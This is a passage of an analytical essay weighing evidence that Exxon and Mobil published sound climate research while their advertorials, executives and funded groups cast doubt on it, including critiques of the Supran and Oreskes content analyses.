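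Supran and Oreskes slightly overstate the case here when they write that such papers and advertisements contradict one another. A scientist can accept that carbon dioxide warms the planet and still doubt how much of the recent warming it has caused. Exxon made the same distinction in its own memos in the early 1980s. The 2004 advertorial did contradict the IPCC's 2001 conclusion about the human role in recent warming, a conclusion Kheshgi had helped to write. ExxonMobil later included IPCC work on its list of publications.

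### Whether one can join the records of two companies

A serious objection to the 1997 examples is that they compare one company's papers with another's advertisements, and two competitors aren't deceiving anyone merely by taking different public views. Vijay Swarup, an ExxonMobil vice president, argued in *Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* (2020) that the 2017 study's conclusion was invalid because the study had obscured the fact that the two corporations were separate. He also complained that it had covered less than 3% of the available advertorials.

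Supran and Oreskes (2020) answered in *Reply to Comment on ‘Assessing ExxonMobil’s climate change communications (1977–2014)’* that ExxonMobil inherited legal and moral responsibility for both companies. That may matter in court, but it doesn't make a Mobil advertisement evidence about how Exxon treated its scientists' findings, which is what a test of staff-driven transparency needs. Their addendum and reply contain better answers, some stronger than others.

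Mobil knew the science it was questioning. An internal Mobil status report from 1983 described a possible warming of 3 to 6 °F if carbon dioxide doubled, probably within the next century. It said that if the estimates were right, melting ice could raise the sea by 15 to 20 feet and flood many coastal cities. The report noted considerable scientific uncertainty and warned that public concern might lead to restrictions on fossil fuels. In 1993 Mobil's charitable foundation was giving $25,000 a year to a Columbia University laboratory to improve a climate model. One benefit listed in the foundation's budget proposal was that Mobil's scientists would get to know some of the leading experts. In 1995 Mobil co-authored an industry primer that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing.

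This is good evidence that Mobil's advertisements conflicted with what its staff had been told. But Mobil had not published climate research on a scale comparable to Exxon's. Its conduct in the 1990s illustrates how an informed company can mislead the public, but it is not evidence of what happens when a company's scientists are free to publish.

The addendum also cites doubts that Exxon itself expressed before the merger. In a 1996 company magazine, Exxon's chief executive Lee Raymond wrote that the United Nations was trying to cut fossil fuel use because of an "unproven theory" about the climate. In a 1998 publication, Exxon compared emission cuts to an insurance policy and concluded that it was not a good time to buy one. The content analysis included both documents in its group without peer review. Of the 35 documents in that group that took a position on the cause, six expressed only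 doubt and six more were mixed. So Exxon promoted doubt while its scientists published, but less consistently than Mobil did, and in outlets that probably reached fewer people than The New York Times.

The evidence from after the merger is the strongest. For the addendum, Supran and Oreskes searched newspaper archives for advertisements by any of the three companies and found 1,448 from 1924 to 2013. Eight research assistants and one of the pair discarded those clearly unrelated to climate change, and the pair then coded the remaining 267. Only 61 took a position on whether humans were warming the planet. Most of the companies' advertisements were about other things, which largely answers Swarup's complaint about the small sample.

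Of the 39 advertisements from 1989 to 2004 that took a position, 28 (72%) expressed doubt, eight acknowledged human-caused warming and two were mixed. ExxonMobil published 16 of the 39 after the merger, and 12 of those (75%) expressed doubt. By subtraction, so did 16 of the 23 earlier ones (70%). If Mobil alone had been responsible for the doubt, one would expect the share to fall once Exxon's management and scientists joined the company, but it did not.

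The larger search weakened Supran and Oreskes's original finding in one respect, although they present it as strengthening the finding. The share of advertisements expressing doubt fell from 81% to 72%. Their first set came from a collection compiled by PolluterWatch, a Greenpeace project, and judging by the change in the totals, only about half of the 13 advertisements they added for the same years expressed doubt. The PolluterWatch collection seems to have contained disproportionately many of the worst examples. Of the 61 advertisements that the addendum counts from 1972 to 2009, 31 express doubt about human-caused climate change and 23 acknowledge it. Supran and Oreskes often use the word "overwhelmingly", which fits the advertisements of 1989 to 2004 but not the whole series.

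### What the chief executives said

Lee Raymond, who ran Exxon and then ExxonMobil, cast doubt on climate science in public, as the company's advertisements did. In the preface to a company report in 2000, he wrote that there did not appear to be a scientific consensus about the effect of fossil fuel use on the climate. He told an industry conference in Kuala Lumpur in 2002 that ExxonMobil did not believe science had demonstrated a link between fossil fuels and warming. In a television interview in 2005, he mentioned sunspots and the wobble of the Earth, and called the evidence for human-caused warming "not compelling". By then, the company's principal climate scientist had spent a decade contributing to IPCC reports that concluded otherwise.

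His successor, Rex Tillerson, accepted more of the science. He told Congress in 2010 that the climate was changing and that greenhouse gases from industry were contributing, and in 2012 he said that rising carbon dioxide would have a warming effect. But he insisted that nobody could predict how large the effect would be. At a shareholder meeting in 2013 he dismissed climate models as "not competent", although the simple models Exxon's scientists used in the 1980s had forecast the warming fairly well.

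Tillerson said in 2015 that the models were not good enough to tell how the effects of 600 parts per million of carbon dioxide would differ from those of 450. But in the 2002 paper that warned of damage to coral reefs and ice sheets, scientists including the company's own had written that a sustained level of 550 could eventually warm the planet by about as much as it had cooled in the last ice age. They added that preventing the damage could require holding the level to 450. They hedged both statements with "could", and the exact warming was and still is uncertain. Still, Tillerson's listeners would not have guessed that ExxonMobil had helped to publish such specific estimates.

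Supran and Oreskes chose these remarks as examples and did not code them, so the remarks don't show how often the two executives expressed doubt. But they make it hard to blame the advertisements on a careless agency or a department left over from Mobil. In 2001 ExxonMobil also sent reporters a press release that promoted two of its advertorials and listed talking points questioning the IPCC's authority.

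### Biased coders and a paid review

When the 2017 study appeared, ExxonMobil called it "inaccurate and preposterous" and said that activists had paid for it, written it and published it. The company said that its statements had been consistent with its understanding of climate science, and that its critics had admitted they were wrong to accuse it of hiding research. Oreskes and Supran (2017), in *Yes, ExxonMobil misled the public*, replied that they had never made that accusation. Throughout the dispute, ExxonMobil has tended to defend its record of publishing, which these two critics accept, and has said much less about whether its advertisements matched what it published.

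Kimberly Neuendorf, a communications professor at Cleveland State University and a specialist in content analysis, wrote a more detailed critique. ExxonMobil paid her to review the study and filed her review in a Texas court in 2018. According to Legal Newsline's *Exxon-funded analysis criticizes study that claimed company misled public about climate change*, her main complaint was that the coders should have had no stake in the result and should not have known what the study was testing. The authors coded the documents themselves, with a graduate student helping to test reliability. Two years earlier, Oreskes had asked on Twitter whether Exxon had deliberately misled the public, and answered, "Of course they did!" Neuendorf also objected to treating two companies as one, letting outside context guide the coding, and drawing conclusions about the public from documents alone.

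Supran and Oreskes responded mostly by attacking the source. They pointed out that Neuendorf's review had not appeared in a peer-reviewed journal, that ExxonMobil had commissioned it to defend itself against lawsuits, and that Swarup, when citing it, had said it was done at the company's request but hadn't mentioned the payment. Neuendorf disclosed the payment at the start of her paper, according to the Washington Free Beacon's *New Study Undermines Accusation ExxonMobil Tried to Mislead Public on Climate Change*. The funding is a reason to check her criticism carefully, but it doesn't make the criticism wrong. The same applies to the original study, which had support from the Rockefeller Family Fund that covered two months of Supran's salary.

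Neuendorf is right about the coders. Two people who share an opinion can agree almost perfectly and both be wrong, so a high alpha doesn't rule out a shared bias. Oreskes and Supran admit that they began with views about the company, and argue that objectivity comes from using objective methods and being willing to change one's mind. Much good research does happen that way, but hiring independent coders would have cost little and would have settled whether those views affected the coding.

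Even so, bias would have to be severe to overturn the main result. The coders disagreed with each other 11% of the time. If they misclassified the 39 advertisements from 1989 to 2004 at that rate, and every error went against the company, about four of the 28 advertisements in the doubt category would move out of it, leaving 24 of 39, or 62%. Nine of the 28 would have to be wrong to bring the share below half. Critics could look for such errors, because the authors published the quotations behind their codings. ExxonMobil had the motive and the money to check all 187 documents, but Swarup disputed none of the findings about individual documents, according to the authors' reply.

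Her objection about the public also has some force. A content analysis can show that an advertisement was misleading, in the sense that it gave a false impression of what scientists thought, but it can't show how many people saw the advertisement or believed it. Supran and Oreskes often write that ExxonMobil "misled the public", which suggests both that its statements were misleading and that people believed them. The documents alone support only the first claim.

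The remaining findings are narrower than the headline but still damaging. From 2000 to 2004 ExxonMobil employed a scientist who accepted human-caused warming in journals and IPCC reports, while the company bought advertisements that mostly cast doubt on it and its chief executive did the same in speeches. Sixteen advertisements are a small sample, but one genuine case is enough for a refutation. Here the papers and advertisements came from the same company in the same years, well after the dates when doubt was no longer excusable under the filter. The case against Exxon in the 1990s rests on a smaller number of company publications and speeches, and the case against Mobil rests on what the company knew.

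### From doubt to "risk" and "demand"

After 2004 the doubt mostly faded from the advertisements. Of those from 2005 onwards that acknowledged human-caused warming, 14 of 15 did so only by implication, usually by discussing energy efficiency or new technology. ExxonMobil never announced that it had changed its position. (Supran and Oreskes treat these implicit acknowledgements as evasive, although the same kind of wording counted in full when it appeared in a scientific paper.)

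Their 2021 study looked at what replaced the doubt. They used software to compare the vocabulary of 76 advertorials with that of the 72 papers and 32 internal documents, and to compare Mobil's advertorials with ExxonMobil's. For each word they calculated a log-likelihood ratio, which measures how surprising the difference in frequency would be if two groups of documents really used the word equally often:

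G² = 2 × Σ O × ln(O/E)

Here O is the number of times the word occurs in each group, E is the number expected if both groups used it at the same rate, and Σ means adding the results for the two groups. The words "risk" and "risks" occur three times in Mobil's advertorials and 46 times in ExxonMobil's. If the two sets were equally long, E would be 24.5 for each and G² would be about 45. The study adjusts for length and reports 50. A value above about 11 would arise by chance less than once in a thousand times.

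"Risk" appeared about once per advertorial after the merger, ten times as often as in an average New York Times article. "Demand" rose from 8 uses to 32, while "global warming" fell from 21 to 2. ExxonMobil increasingly described climate change as a possible side effect of supplying the energy people needed, and it advised readers on saving electricity and improving their cars' mileage. Exxon's internal documents had been more direct about the source of the problem, using the phrase "fossil fuel combustion" 48 times, compared with once in all the advertorials.

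Some of these contrasts reflect only the type of writing, not deception. For example, "et al" occurs 4,001 times in the papers and never in the advertorials. Comparing earlier and later advertorials is more informative because the format stayed the same, although the owner and the decade changed. ExxonMobil spokesman Casey Norton called the research "clearly part of a litigation strategy" in Inside Climate News' *From Denial to Ambiguity*. Supran did tell the same outlet that he hoped the research would serve as evidence in court.

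Climate scientists use the word "risk" constantly, and Supran and Oreskes accept that it can be used correctly. They object that it let ExxonMobil sound as if it agreed with scientists without committing itself to anything. In its corporate citizenship report for 2005, the company printed a question from a member of the public asking why it would not recognise that climate change was real. It replied that it "recognizes the risk of climate change", but in the same report it questioned at length whether humans were the cause. Tobacco companies had used the word similarly in the 1990s, when the cigarette maker Reynolds told staff in a training manual to describe smoking as a risk factor but not as a proven cause of disease.

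This later style of advertising is harder for a company's scientists to counter by publishing. A journal article can contradict the claim that nobody knows whether greenhouse gases warm the planet, but not the statements that demand for energy is growing or that climate change poses risks, because both are true. The advertisements mislead through emphasis, which a reader could notice only by already knowing what the company chose to leave out.

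## Why Exxon did climate research, and whom else it paid

Exxon paid for climate research partly so that scientists and officials would listen to it before governments decided what to do about fossil fuels. That required sound science and open publication, but neither restricted what Exxon could tell the public or which outside groups it could fund. This largely explains how the company produced both honest papers and misleading advertisements for years. The evidence is a small set of internal documents, most of which reached the public through people who had already taken a side.

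### The case for a research team

Henry Shaw, who ran Exxon's carbon dioxide research until 1981, made the case for it in a December 1978 letter to Edward David, then president of the company's research arm. He proposed a set of "highly visible programs" (Exxon, 1978). A tanker would measure carbon dioxide in the sea and the air, and drilling ships would measure how quickly the gas passed between the two. About 100 bottles of old wine would help show where the extra carbon dioxide had come from. Grapes take up carbon from the air of the year in which they grow, and fossil fuels contain almost no carbon-14, a radioactive form that decays over thousands of years. After allowing for age, a vintage with less carbon-14 came from a year when more of the carbon in the air was from fossil fuels. Shaw estimated the total cost at $8 million up to 1984 and hoped the US Department of Energy would pay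 part of it.

Exxon needed to know what the greenhouse effect might do to its business, Shaw wrote, so it had to develop "a credible scientific team" that could judge the evidence and "carry bad news, if any, to the corporation". He did not propose that the team carry bad news to anyone outside Exxon. He wrote that scientists, the government and Exxon's own managers would all have to respect the team, and that its work would also improve the company's image and have "great public relations value".

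The company was fairly open about these motives. In March 1979 it presented the plan to Lester Machta, who headed a laboratory at the US government's National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The slides listed public relations among Exxon's reasons, along with the hope that better information would "reduce the business risk of inadequate government policy". The government chose not to take part. Exxon paid for the tanker project by itself and never did the wine study.

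Edward Garvey, the young engineer who worked on the tanker, understood from his supervisors that Exxon wanted "a place at the table" when scientists and policymakers discussed the climate. In *Written Statement to the Congressional Oversight Committee*, Garvey (2019) also recalled that the project's partners at Columbia University insisted on being free to share and publish the findings without restriction. Exxon wanted these scientists because their reputations would make the work credible, so the scientists could set terms. Some of the openness in the Exxon record therefore came from outside academics, who didn't depend on the company for their jobs. In a memo, Shaw (1979) also advised hiring a scientist with a national reputation to lead the work and attract talent.

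The 1978 letter is weak evidence of why Shaw wanted the research, because anyone asking a company for money will explain how it stands to gain. A scientist who sincerely wanted to find out about warming would have written much the same letter as one who cared only about Exxon's image. Banerjee, Song and Hasemyer (2015) reported in Inside Climate News that Shaw's colleague Harold Weinberg had written earlier that year of "a project aimed at benefitting mankind". Both motives were probably present, and in 1978 both were reasons to do the same research.

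### What Exxon gained by publishing

Exxon had a draft plan for publicising its climate research by July 1980, according to *1980 Internal Exxon Memorandum*, an entry in Climate Files, an online archive of company papers. The plan, which Supran and Oreskes quote, said Exxon was doing the research because "future public decisions" about carbon dioxide could limit the burning of fossil fuels. Exxon took advice from outside public relations consultants and aimed the plan at "opinion leaders who are not scientists". An internal review in 1981 added that the research helped Exxon understand the government's own carbon dioxide programme, which the company needed to do for its planning.

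The same mixture appears in Roger Cohen's letter of September 1982, in which he called it an ethical responsibility to permit publication. In the preceding sentence, he gave two reasons for Exxon to continue the research: the subject might affect future energy use, and the work would give the company "the credentials required to speak with authority in this area". Cohen evidently saw no conflict between these reasons and the duty to publish, and in 1982 there was none. A man who had worked at Exxon for twenty years and at Mobil for ten considered ExxonMobil far more ethical than many other large corporations, but he later wrote that much of its ethical behaviour came from a calculation that it was "cheaper in the long run to be ethical than unethical" (quoted in IBTimes UK's *ExxonMobil funded naysayers for decades despite knowing about climate change*).

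Exxon's climate research gave it real credentials. David Slade, who managed the Energy Department's carbon dioxide research, told Shaw in 1979 that the company's plans were "very responsible action" and that he hoped other companies would follow. According to Banerjee and colleagues, Exxon's researchers often said in the early 1980s that unbiased science would give the company legitimacy in helping shape climate laws.

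But Exxon could earn this standing only with good science. Other specialists would soon have noticed slanted results, and the company would have lost the respect it funded the research to gain. A manager who cared only about the oil business therefore had good reason to leave the scientists alone and let them publish. So when a company lets its scientists publish, outsiders learn very little about whether its managers accept what the papers imply.

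Publishing research didn't commit Exxon to anything either. Other scientists hold researchers to the methods and conclusions they publish, but journals don't check whether the researchers' employer contradicts them in a newspaper. The company could even use its scientific standing to dispute the field's conclusions. Supran and Oreskes cite a 2002 document as an example of ExxonMobil appealing to its research credentials with government officials. The document's author complained of the IPCC's "all-too-apparent bias" and claimed that it played down uncertainty. By then, the company's principal climate scientist had helped write two IPCC reports.

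### The cuts and the Sprow memo

Climate research was never a large expense for Exxon. Banerjee and colleagues put the tanker project's budget at just over $1 million for three years, while Garvey recalls spending of more than $900,000 a year at its peak. On either figure, the project took well under 1% of the research arm's annual budget of $300 million. Even so, Exxon was reluctant to expand its climate work. According to Climate Files, a 1981 study advised against doing so because the existing programmes were adequate.

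When the oil market turned down about two years after the modellers arrived, Exxon laid off staff and abruptly ended the tanker project. Garvey's team had not finished processing its data and had published only one journal article, about the measuring equipment. The results reached the public because Columbia's scientists also had the data and later used it in several papers.

Exxon was making cuts everywhere, so the cuts to its climate research are weak evidence of its motive. The cheaper modelling work survived. In 1984 the research arm said its approach was to "establish a scientific presence" through modelling, support some outside work and keep up with new developments, all of which a handful of modellers could do.

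In June 1988 the NASA scientist James Hansen told the US Congress that human-caused warming had begun. By August an Exxon public affairs manager had drafted a memo headed "The Greenhouse Effect". The Los Angeles Times reports that he noted the scientific consensus on the role of fossil fuels and then advised the company to emphasise uncertainty. Brian Flannery, the former modeller, told the newspaper that the company was understandably worried about the simplistic and drastic regulations governments were considering. "This isn't like making low-fat yogurt," he said. He may well have been right that cutting emissions would be difficult. That gave Exxon a reason to argue about costs, which it also did, but not to cast doubt on the science.

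A few months after Hansen's testimony, Frank Sprow, Exxon's head of corporate research, warned colleagues in a memo that if the world agreed on a need to act, "substantial negative impacts on Exxon could occur". He wrote that any additional research on the greenhouse effect should therefore have two main purposes, to "protect the value of our resources (oil, gas, coal)" and to "preserve Exxon's business options". Sprow confirmed to The Wall Street Journal that Exxon had adopted the memo as policy (Matthews and Eaton, 2023, *Inside Exxon's Strategy to Downplay Climate Change*). The company stopped most of its in-house climate research and paid universities and research organisations to do such work instead. Corporate research was to concentrate on "science to support our business".

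Sprow's memo is much better evidence of the research's purpose than Shaw's letter. Unlike Shaw, Sprow was not asking for money. He was in charge of the research, stated what it was for, and confirmed decades later that the company had followed his advice. Shaw had wanted a team that could bring managers bad news, whereas Sprow started from the assets that such news might threaten. Martin Hoffert, the modellers' outside consultant, read the memo as an indirect way of saying that Exxon would stay in oil and do everything it could to make money from it.

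The memo is also relevant to whether managers influenced what the company's scientists studied, which counting documents could not settle. ExxonMobil's papers seldom discussed harm, and Sprow's policy would tend to produce such papers, although the parts of his memo that the Journal quotes do not mention particular topics.

The quoted parts of the memo contain no instruction to hide or change a result. Exxon could follow Sprow's policy and still let its remaining climate scientists publish honestly, as it did. For transparency that depends on staff, cutting research is in some ways worse than censorship. A scientist whose manager suppresses a paper can object, resign or leak it. If the company stops most of the research, few employees will know of a new danger, and they will have no hidden finding to reveal.

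### The Global Climate Coalition and the 1998 plan

Exxon and Mobil were founding members of the Global Climate Coalition, an industry group set up in 1989 that opposed government limits on emissions. In the early 1990s the coalition gave politicians and journalists a briefing that called the role of greenhouse gases in climate change "not well understood". But in the 1995 internal primer that Mobil drafted, the coalition rejected the contrarians' arguments and called the scientific basis for the greenhouse effect and the potential impact of human emissions "well established". Common Dreams (2016) quotes both documents.

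The comparison is a little unfair, because the science moved on between the early 1990s and 1995. It is fairer to compare the primer with the coalition's communications plan from the same year, 1995. *Written Testimony submitted to the U.S. Senate Committee On The Budget* (Supran, 2024) lists the plan's main public messages, the first of which was "continued uncertainty of the science". The others concerned lost jobs, higher energy costs and the surrender of American sovereignty to international officials. A defender could reasonably say that the primer accepted the basic physics while the plan referred to how much warming would follow, but the coalition's earlier briefing had not drawn that distinction.

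In 1996 the coalition went further and accused Ben Santer, a climate scientist at a US national laboratory, of manipulating the IPCC's review process, in a briefing called "The IPCC: Institutionalized 'Scientific Cleansing'?" Santer was the lead author of the 1995 IPCC chapter on human influence, which contained the IPCC's most important finding. Exxon belonged to the coalition that was trying to discredit this finding, even though its own scientist Haroon Kheshgi had contributed to the chapter.

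The coalition spent $13 million campaigning against the Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 agreement on binding emission limits. After President George W. Bush rejected the protocol, the State Department told the coalition that he had done so "in part based on input from you", according to Supran. The coalition probably mattered, but officials often flatter lobbyists, and American politics already favoured rejection. In 1997 the Senate had voted 95 to 0 against joining any such treaty that exempted developing countries.

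In 1998 the American Petroleum Institute, the US oil industry's largest trade association, prepared a communications plan with help from Exxon, Chevron, utility companies and several advocacy groups. The planners wrote that "victory will be achieved" when average citizens and the media recognised uncertainties in climate science. They defined success by what people believed about the science, regardless of what researchers might find next. *Decades of Deceit* (Merner, Mulvey and colleagues, 2025), a report for the Union of Concerned Scientists, which campaigns against the oil companies, calls the plan a road map for increasing public uncertainty.

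Somebody leaked the plan the same year, which gave the public much plainer evidence of intent than any journal article could. ExxonMobil still ran its "Unsettled Science" advertisement two years later and kept running advertisements that cast doubt on climate science until 2004.

### Grants to think tanks

According to Supran, ExxonMobil gave $39 million between 1992 and 2017 to 73 organisations that denied climate change. He counts grants by recipient, not by purpose, so the total depends on which organisations are classed as denying climate change, and it may include money for work on taxes or trade. It therefore does not measure what the company spent on climate denial itself. Other payments, such as membership fees to trade associations, would be additional.

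ExxonMobil could easily afford $39 million over 26 years, which is $1.5 million a year, or about $20,000 a year for each organisation. The payments could also help persuade readers who would distrust an oil company's advertising but might trust an independent institute or a professor. Willie Soon, an astrophysicist who blamed sunspots for warming, received $1.25 million from fossil fuel interests, including ExxonMobil. He described his articles to funders as "deliverables" and often failed to disclose the payments in them.

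The consulting firm FTI ran Energy in Depth, a campaign website started in 2009 with backing from ExxonMobil and other producers. Merner and colleagues found a trade show presentation in which FTI explained why companies use such platforms: they can "say, do and write things that individual company employees cannot and should not". Keith McCoy, then a senior ExxonMobil lobbyist, admitted in a video interview in 2021 that the company had used front groups in its fight against climate science.

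In 2006 the Royal Society, Britain's academy of sciences, wrote to ExxonMobil complaining about its "inaccurate and misleading" statements on climate science. Bob Ward, who managed the academy's policy communication, demanded that the company stop funding dozens of organisations that he said were distorting the evidence. ExxonMobil replied that greenhouse gases posed "risks that may prove significant for society and ecosystems". Banerjee and colleagues report that in 2008, under pressure from shareholders as well, the company announced that it would stop funding several policy groups. It said it was doing so because their views on the climate could distract people from the question of how to supply the world with energy.

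The announcement covered only some groups, so later grants to others did not strictly break it. But in 2015 a company spokesman said, without any such limit, that "ExxonMobil does not fund climate denial". Supran reports that in 2017, nine years after the announcement, the company gave $1.5 million to 11 organisations that he classes as climate-denying. The company had narrowed its list of recipients, but it was still giving almost exactly its yearly average for the whole period, if Supran counted 2017 as he counted the other years. Inflation had made that amount worth somewhat less.

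Supran also estimates that ExxonMobil gave at least $1.88 million between 2007 and 2016 to members of Congress who denied climate change. These donations are weaker evidence that the company wanted to spread doubt, because an oil company would want to support many of the same politicians for their views on drilling and tax.

### Tillerson's executives in private

Records that Matthews and Eaton described in 2023 made Rex Tillerson, who became chief executive in 2006, look less moderate on climate than his reputation suggested. ExxonMobil had given millions of pages to New York's attorney general during an investigation that ended in a lawsuit. The two reporters saw summaries of the documents that the company's lawyers considered most significant.

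In 2012 Kheshgi told colleagues by email that Tillerson, the chief executive, was "dissatisfied with media coverage" of a warning by IPCC scientists about what might happen if the world warmed by more than 4 °C by 2100. Tillerson had told Kheshgi that the scenario was "not credible". According to Kheshgi, Tillerson wanted the company to engage with the IPCC "to influence" it, as well as to gather information.

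None of the records that Matthews and Eaton describe show that Kheshgi changed a word of an IPCC report at Tillerson's request. Governments and campaign groups also try to influence the IPCC, mostly by sending comments and nominating authors. Chris Field, who co-chaired one of its working groups at the time, said that its procedures prevent undue influence and that the Exxon scientists he had dealt with were professional. But the email does show how Exxon benefited from its standing in research, because Tillerson could send a scientist who had spent two decades earning other scientists' respect.

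A note from 2011 is more damaging. Tillerson had asked his staff to delete the words "weather extremes and storms" from a draft disclosure about carbon emissions. His chief of staff explained that even mentioning a possible link between climate change and weather risked "giving the notion more credibility than he would like". Researchers were more cautious about that link in 2011 than they are now. Still, the explanation was about what readers might come to believe, in a document that was supposed to inform them.

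According to other records, ExxonMobil staff worked to "de-couple climate change and the Arctic" while the company was preparing to explore the Russian Arctic. At a board meeting in April 2015, Tillerson called the goal of limiting warming to 2 °C "something magical" and asked who was to say that 2.5 °C was not good enough. That December the company publicly supported the Paris climate agreement, which includes that goal. Tillerson's question was about how much cost is worth bearing. People can reasonably disagree about that, but the public would have learned something from hearing him ask it.

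Matthews and Eaton also report that the company's researchers kept supporting work that cast doubt on climate science after the 2008 announcement. Their main example, from later that year, is weak. A manager supported helping the American Petroleum Institute to write a paper on "uncertainty in measuring GHGs" (greenhouse gases). The reporters describe this as a paper about uncertainty in climate science, but the phrase could equally describe a technical guide to measuring a refinery's emissions. In another record, a researcher preparing for an internal meeting in 2012 asked whether any sceptical arguments were "not yet disproven", a question that a conscientious scientist might ask.

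ExxonMobil did not answer the reporters' detailed questions. Its chief executive, Darren Woods, said that the information "seems bad" when people take it out of context, and that he knew some of the authors had good intentions. He also said that the old emails and notes did not matter because the company was now spending billions to cut emissions. A spokesperson told NPR that the company had repeatedly acknowledged that "climate change is real", as NHPR's *Exxon minimized climate change internally after conceding that fossil fuels cause it* (2023) reports.

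### What the memos can show about motive

The complaint about context has some merit. *Affidavit of Justin Anderson*, filed in court on ExxonMobil's behalf in December 2020, lists passages that Massachusetts left out when it quoted seven of the early documents against the company. One omission was serious. The state wrote that Exxon had likened the effects of warming to "nuclear holocaust or world famine", but the 1980 memo it was quoting, by Shaw and a colleague, reported the view that carbon dioxide was "not as significant to mankind" as either, and that society could adapt.

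Most of the other omissions matter less. They are statements of uncertainty that any careful scientist would have made in the early 1980s, and they do not change the documents' account of the likely warming. Anderson can also be selective. He objected that Cohen's 1982 letter did not discuss climate-related risks to Exxon's business. It did not do so directly, but Cohen wrote that the research might matter for "future energy scenarios", which are relevant to an oil company's business.

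Selection is a larger problem than misquotation. The reporters behind the 2015 series published several dozen of the thousands of documents they reviewed, according to Inside Climate News' *More Exxon Documents Show How Much It Knew About Climate 35 Years Ago*. The Rockefeller Brothers Fund, a charity that has campaigned on climate change, was one of the outlet's most significant funders, though an article in The New York Review of Books by people at a sister fund says they did not know about the project. ExxonMobil calls the affair "a coordinated campaign perpetuated by activist groups", in a statement quoted by MasterResource, a free-market energy blog. In the 2023 case, the company's own lawyers made the first selection, and lawyers preparing for a lawsuit look for documents that could hurt their client. Neither set can show what a typical Exxon memo was like. A striking memo is still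 evidence of what its author thought, but reading it alongside a hundred dull ones might change how much weight it deserves.

MasterResource also objects that memos by individual employees are not company policy. That is a fair objection to some of them, such as the 1979 memo in which a summer intern concluded that the industry might have to leave most of its reserves in the ground. But Sprow himself says that Exxon adopted his memo, and in May 1981 Shaw wrote David a summary of what he called the company's current position. Shaw expected 3 °C of warming if carbon dioxide doubled, and thought there was time for an "orderly transition" to other fuels if governments decided to restrict fossil fuel use.

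Hoffert testified to Congress in 2019 that "Exxon was publicly promoting views that its own scientists knew were wrong", and he called this immoral. Merner and colleagues wrongly describe him as a former head of Exxon's research division. He was an outside consultant, so he was well placed to know what the modellers believed in the 1980s but not why executives acted as they did. Cohen's later account partly supports him. According to Inside Climate News, Cohen called the case for human-caused warming "flimsy" in a 2008 essay, but wrote that while at Exxon he had been "well convinced" of it, like most technically trained people. Flannery had become a public sceptic by the early 1990s, while still at the company. So Hoffert's statement is fair for the scientists he worked with in the 1980s, but not for all of them afterwards.

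The memos date from 1978 to 2015, and their writers included laboratory scientists, public affairs staff and subordinates of three chief executives. Supran and Oreskes nevertheless combine quotations from 1978, 1980 and the late 1980s in one diagram of the company's "strategic approach", which shows research and public relations as two branches of a single plan. According to Inside Climate News, however, Exxon did honest research for about a decade and then changed direction around 1989.

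The second account fits the documents better. Supran and Oreskes link Exxon's 1980 communications plan to the first climate advertorial in 1989, but Mobil ran that advertorial, so it could not have been carrying out Exxon's plan. No known memo from before 1988 proposes using the research as cover for spreading doubt. It seems more likely that Shaw and his colleagues built up the company's scientific standing for mostly respectable reasons, and other managers later found it compatible with a campaign Shaw had not planned. If so, the scientists may have been sincere, and right about their employer at the time, even though their openness ended up doing little to protect the public.

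## How many people the papers and the advertisements reached

Probably few people besides specialists read the climate papers by Exxon's scientists, whereas Mobil and later ExxonMobil advertised in a newspaper with millions of readers. Experiments suggest that messages like those in the advertisements can lower people's estimates of how much scientists agree, at least briefly. It is much harder to establish whether the advertisements delayed climate policy, because so many other companies and politicians were also trying to delay it.

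### Citations, circulation and price

Supran and Oreskes estimated the papers' readership from how often they were cited. The company's peer-reviewed publications had a median of 21 citations and a mean of 60, which was higher because a few papers were widely cited. They inferred that a typical publication had tens to hundreds of readers. Publications without peer review had a median of 2 citations and a mean of 9. Outsiders would have struggled to get the papers, because most were in journals that only academic libraries bought. Supran and Oreskes needed two university libraries and loans from abroad to collect them.

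Mobil, and ExxonMobil after the merger, ran an advertorial in The New York Times every Thursday from 1972 to 2001, on many subjects. They bought a quarter of all the advertorials on the page opposite the editorials, at a discounted price of about $31,000 each in 2016 dollars. At that price, the 36 on climate change cost about $1.1 million, compared with roughly $3 million in the same dollars for Exxon's tanker project. An oil company could therefore present its views on the climate to millions of readers dozens of times for much less than one research project cost. For a similar price per advertisement, Exxon could also have told those readers what its own scientists had forecast.

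Citations are a poor measure of readership, though. They miss officials, students and engineers who read a paper but publish nothing, and some authors cite papers they have not read. *Balance as bias, resolute on the retreat* (McAllister, Daly and colleagues, 2021), a study of newspaper coverage, had 28,264 downloads on its publisher's website and 49 citations in a University of Colorado database, or nearly 600 downloads per citation. The paper is free to read online, some downloads are surely repeats, and the two counts may date from different years. A journal article from 1985 would have had far fewer readers per citation, but nobody knows how many fewer.

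The comparison also understates the papers' relative reach, because a newspaper's readership includes people who didn't read the advertisement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50 people read a paper for each citation and 2% of a million newspaper readers read an advertisement. The median paper would have 1,050 readers and the advertisement 20,000. That gap is far smaller than one between hundreds and millions, but it is still large, and the company could buy another advertisement the following week.

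### Which readers mattered

A paper with a hundred readers can be influential if some of them write the reports that governments rely on. Exxon's papers had such readers, and its scientists helped write some of those reports. Supran and Oreskes left IPCC reports out of their citation count, including the ones that Haroon Kheshgi contributed to. This was reasonable, because hundreds of people write an IPCC report and its citations are a poor guide to any one person's contribution. But the count omits what were probably the most widely read documents any Exxon scientist worked on.

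Through the IPCC, Exxon's research could influence ministers and reporters who never opened a journal. The IPCC combined the work of many scientists, and university researchers had published forecasts much like Exxon's, so the world did not need the company's papers to find out about global warming. Exxon could have made a distinctive contribution by showing that an oil company's own experts agreed, but readers of the IPCC's assessments would have noticed this only if they recognised Kheshgi's name in a list of authors.

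The advertisers also wanted to reach influential readers. Herb Schmertz, who ran Mobil's public relations, described his aim as "influencing the influencers", according to the climate news outlet Drilled. By the early 1990s Mobil was also running regular editorials in USA Today, The Economist, Time and more than a dozen other publications, and it had worked with the Los Angeles Times to find out what opinion leaders thought of them. Political scientists call this outside lobbying, which means influencing lawmakers through public opinion rather than through direct contact with lawmakers and officials (inside lobbying). An official who relied on advisers' summaries of the IPCC's findings might well have read Mobil's opinion of those findings directly in a newspaper.

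### What a single message can do

Cooper and Nownes (2004), in *Money well spent*, tested the effect of a real ExxonMobil advertorial from The New York Times by questioning participants before and after they read it and comparing them with a control group. The advertorial substantially changed how important participants considered the issue, but not their opinion of the company. It had more effect on people who trusted the media. Supran and Oreskes cite this experiment as evidence of the advertisements' impact. The experiment suggests that readers notice the advertisements, but someone can come to think an issue more important without believing anything false about it.

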